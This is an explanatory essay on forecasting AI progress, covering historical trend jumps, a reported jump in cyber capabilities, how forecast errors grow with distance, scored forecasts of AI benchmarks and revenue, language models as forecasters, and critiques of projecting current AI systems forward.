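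Whether a trend has jumped also depends on the curve being extended. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential fitted to the sizes of British warships. But those sizes had followed something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The same hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

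The pace of progress after a jump is hard to predict from the jump alone. After the record-breaking superconductor of 1987, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. But after the Egyptians built the pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends: the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom. It found no jump of even ten years' progress in either, but it had only two years of image-recognition results from before AlexNet.

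### Seven months ahead of trend

By this standard, the most discussed AI jump of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's gain in cyber capabilities, was very small. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The benchmarks mostly test how well models exploit known software flaws.

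But ten years is an extremely high threshold for AI. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about 250-million-fold in ten years. A model seven months ahead of that trend would have about three times the expected horizon, which is enough to disrupt a company's or government's plans. The cybersecurity trend started only in early 2025, so seven months is nearly half its length.

Not everyone accepts that there was a jump. In *The AI security landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says the latest models' cyber abilities follow a longstanding trend. Epoch AI attributes some of the earlier disagreement to measurement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were too close to saturation to distinguish the two models. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap.

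The evidence is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Serious flaws recorded among 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

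The jump was also narrower than it seemed in the debate, since outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the general ECI. AI Impacts found a similar difference between narrow and broad measures. Thirteen of 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of a ship, jumped at least ten years ahead of trend at some point, compared with two of six trends in measures closer to a product's purpose.

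### How errors grow with distance

Ordinary shocks also push a trend off course, and their effects accumulate. A forecaster who fits a line to past data treats an unusually good year as a temporary deviation and expects the next result to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk, in which the gain is permanent and the forecast starts from the latest value.

The simple error formula given earlier assumes that each year's shock is independent. In the historical data, a fast year tended to follow another fast year. With θ for the strength of that carryover, the variance of the error becomes

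v × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

As before, v is the variance of one year's change, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and τ is the number of years ahead. Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. The table shows the typical error as a multiple of a typical one-year shock. It leaves out the uncertainty about v.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks, 5 yearly changes | θ = 0.63, 5 yearly changes | θ = 0.63, 16 yearly changes |
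|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 9.1 |

If the shocks to a trend are independent and a forecast covers more years than the historical record, misjudging the average yearly change contributes more to the forecast's error than future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on six years of costs and extending up to 20 years ahead. With a θ of 0.63, the formula matched the errors well over the whole range, while the version with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Forecasts were more accurate when they used longer records, of up to 16 yearly changes. This suggests most technologies improved at a fairly stable rate, so old data remained useful.

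The model has no term for a break in the trend, but some of the 53 technologies did have breaks, and the measured errors include their effect. A forecaster who applies these error ranges to AI assumes that breaks in AI progress will be about as frequent and as large as they were for chemicals, solar panels and computer chips. The study also left out the 13 of 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over their full records, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will end up in that group.

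Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest of those in the study, and its typical yearly shock was a factor of 2.3. With a trend estimated from five yearly changes and a θ of 0.63, a two-year forecast for such a technology would typically be wrong by a factor of about five. That is slightly more than the difference after two years between forecasts using seven-month and 4.3-month doubling times. AI may be steadier than DNA sequencing, but a forecast that uses the right doubling time could still be far off.

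### Scored forecasts of AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they expected 57% and the best score was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Another group of experienced forecasters had given only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

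Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, so scoring them on a single date is a noisy test of the forecasters.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, listing the improvements he expected and how much each might add. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had forgotten that later models would also train on more data, but his ranges were wide enough to cover the omission. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. The contest's professional forecasters were far off on MMLU again.

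In the 2025 survey of 421 forecasters described earlier, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, and others answered after. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24% before 2025 began, which already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of the year. The later group gave much higher numbers.

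The survey's largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of the miss. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it rose to about 4.8 times its starting level. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

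Greenblatt first overestimated progress and then underestimated it. Early in 2025 he thought it plausible that the time horizon would reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, so he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He also expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which would bring it to two work weeks around the start of 2028. By November 2026 the reported horizon was already about one work week. Even at the pace he expected, it would reach two work weeks around May 2027.

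Cotra may have overcorrected too. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours after Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The work week reported in November is about 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast and is well below her March guess. The January range looks better now than it did in March, though the year isn't over and METR's new tasks make the comparison rough.

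Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. For each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status in mid-August.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
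| Logistics | Organize a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

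Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. The August results are still compatible with her probabilities, which imply that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

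### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts in the same contests and surveys were too high. In Steinhardt's contest, image classifiers improved more slowly than expected at resisting deliberately misleading pictures. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario. A year later, the AI Futures Project's model badly underestimated progress.

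The boldest public predictions did worse. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did.

These cases are too few and too hand-picked to show how biased AI forecasts are in general. People may be more likely to publicly review their forecasts when the results surprised them. Long-range questions also take years to settle. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) notes that only 69 of 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had a clear answer by June 2023. For the most distant forecasts, we can only observe how they change. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date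 for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can extend trends too, and newer ones are usually better at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points per question each month in forecasting tournaments. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts when a series grows faster and faster and may suddenly change course, which matters for AI trends.

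To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure made them fall. They gave about 30 language models 60 steps of the rise as unlabeled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles of a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers repeated the test with series that grew linearly before a similar drop, and then tried real data. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with higher ECI scores forecast better.

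| Series | Correlation between ECI and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (no clear relation) |

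Capable models did well when a drop followed straight-line growth, so the drop alone can't explain the failure. The failure occurs only when the drop follows accelerating growth. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they had changed course, and this selection could exaggerate the problem. The measles data are a fairer test because they include every usable season before the vaccine.

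The error was mostly in the 90th percentile. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the exponential growth but hardly changed their lower ones. Suppose the outcome is 100, and two models put the 90th percentile at 1,000 and 100,000. The standard penalty for an overestimate at that percentile is a tenth of its distance from the outcome, so the models' penalties are 90 and 9,990. But if both had given a 15% chance that the outcome would exceed 500, a yes-or-no question about that threshold would score them equally. Forecasting tests that use only yes-or-no questions can therefore miss the problem. In a strategy game that Merrill and colleagues also used, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions and worse on full distributions.

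Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, larger size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each made the errors worse. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, giving a median forecast about seven million times too high.

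AI capability trends have the same risky shape, so a forecaster who asks a language model to extend one should check the forecast's upper percentiles with particular care. High upper estimates can still be right if growth continues. Among the tested models, the more capable ones were better at forecasting measles two weeks ahead. All of them had ECI scores of 155 or less, far below Claude Fable 5.2's 174, so the newest models may behave differently.

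### Projecting the current kind of system

People make a related mistake when they imagine future AI as a better version of the AI they know. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives examples from several periods. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Neural networks then learned tasks for which nobody had written rules. In the late 2010s, it was popular among economists to treat AI as a cheap source of predictions, because most systems of the time classified or predicted things. Later systems generated text, images and programs. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming and mathematics.

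Erdil sees the same mistake in economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts from the 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, that language models might affect. It assumes that 23% of those would be profitable to automate, based on a study of computer vision, and that the cost of doing them would fall by about 15%. It leaves out new kinds of AI that could do other tasks.

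Erdil picked these failures with hindsight, and they mostly concern which tasks AI would learn rather than how fast a known measure would rise. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already partly do. A broad measure such as the ECI also avoids part of the problem, because new kinds of systems raise the same score. But a forecast based on older kinds of systems can still be too low, as happened with the low forecasts for AI agents made just before reasoning models spread.

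For tasks that no AI can do yet, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He estimates that thirty years of human life involve about 10²⁴ operations of learning. Developers had already passed that figure, so he concludes that they needed better algorithms. His lower bound for the compute needed to find them is what developers had already used, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and his upper bound is 10⁴⁵, a rough limit on what evolution could have used. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between these bounds. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 ranges, giving up to a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute.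 The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that every range is equally likely, which no past trend can test.
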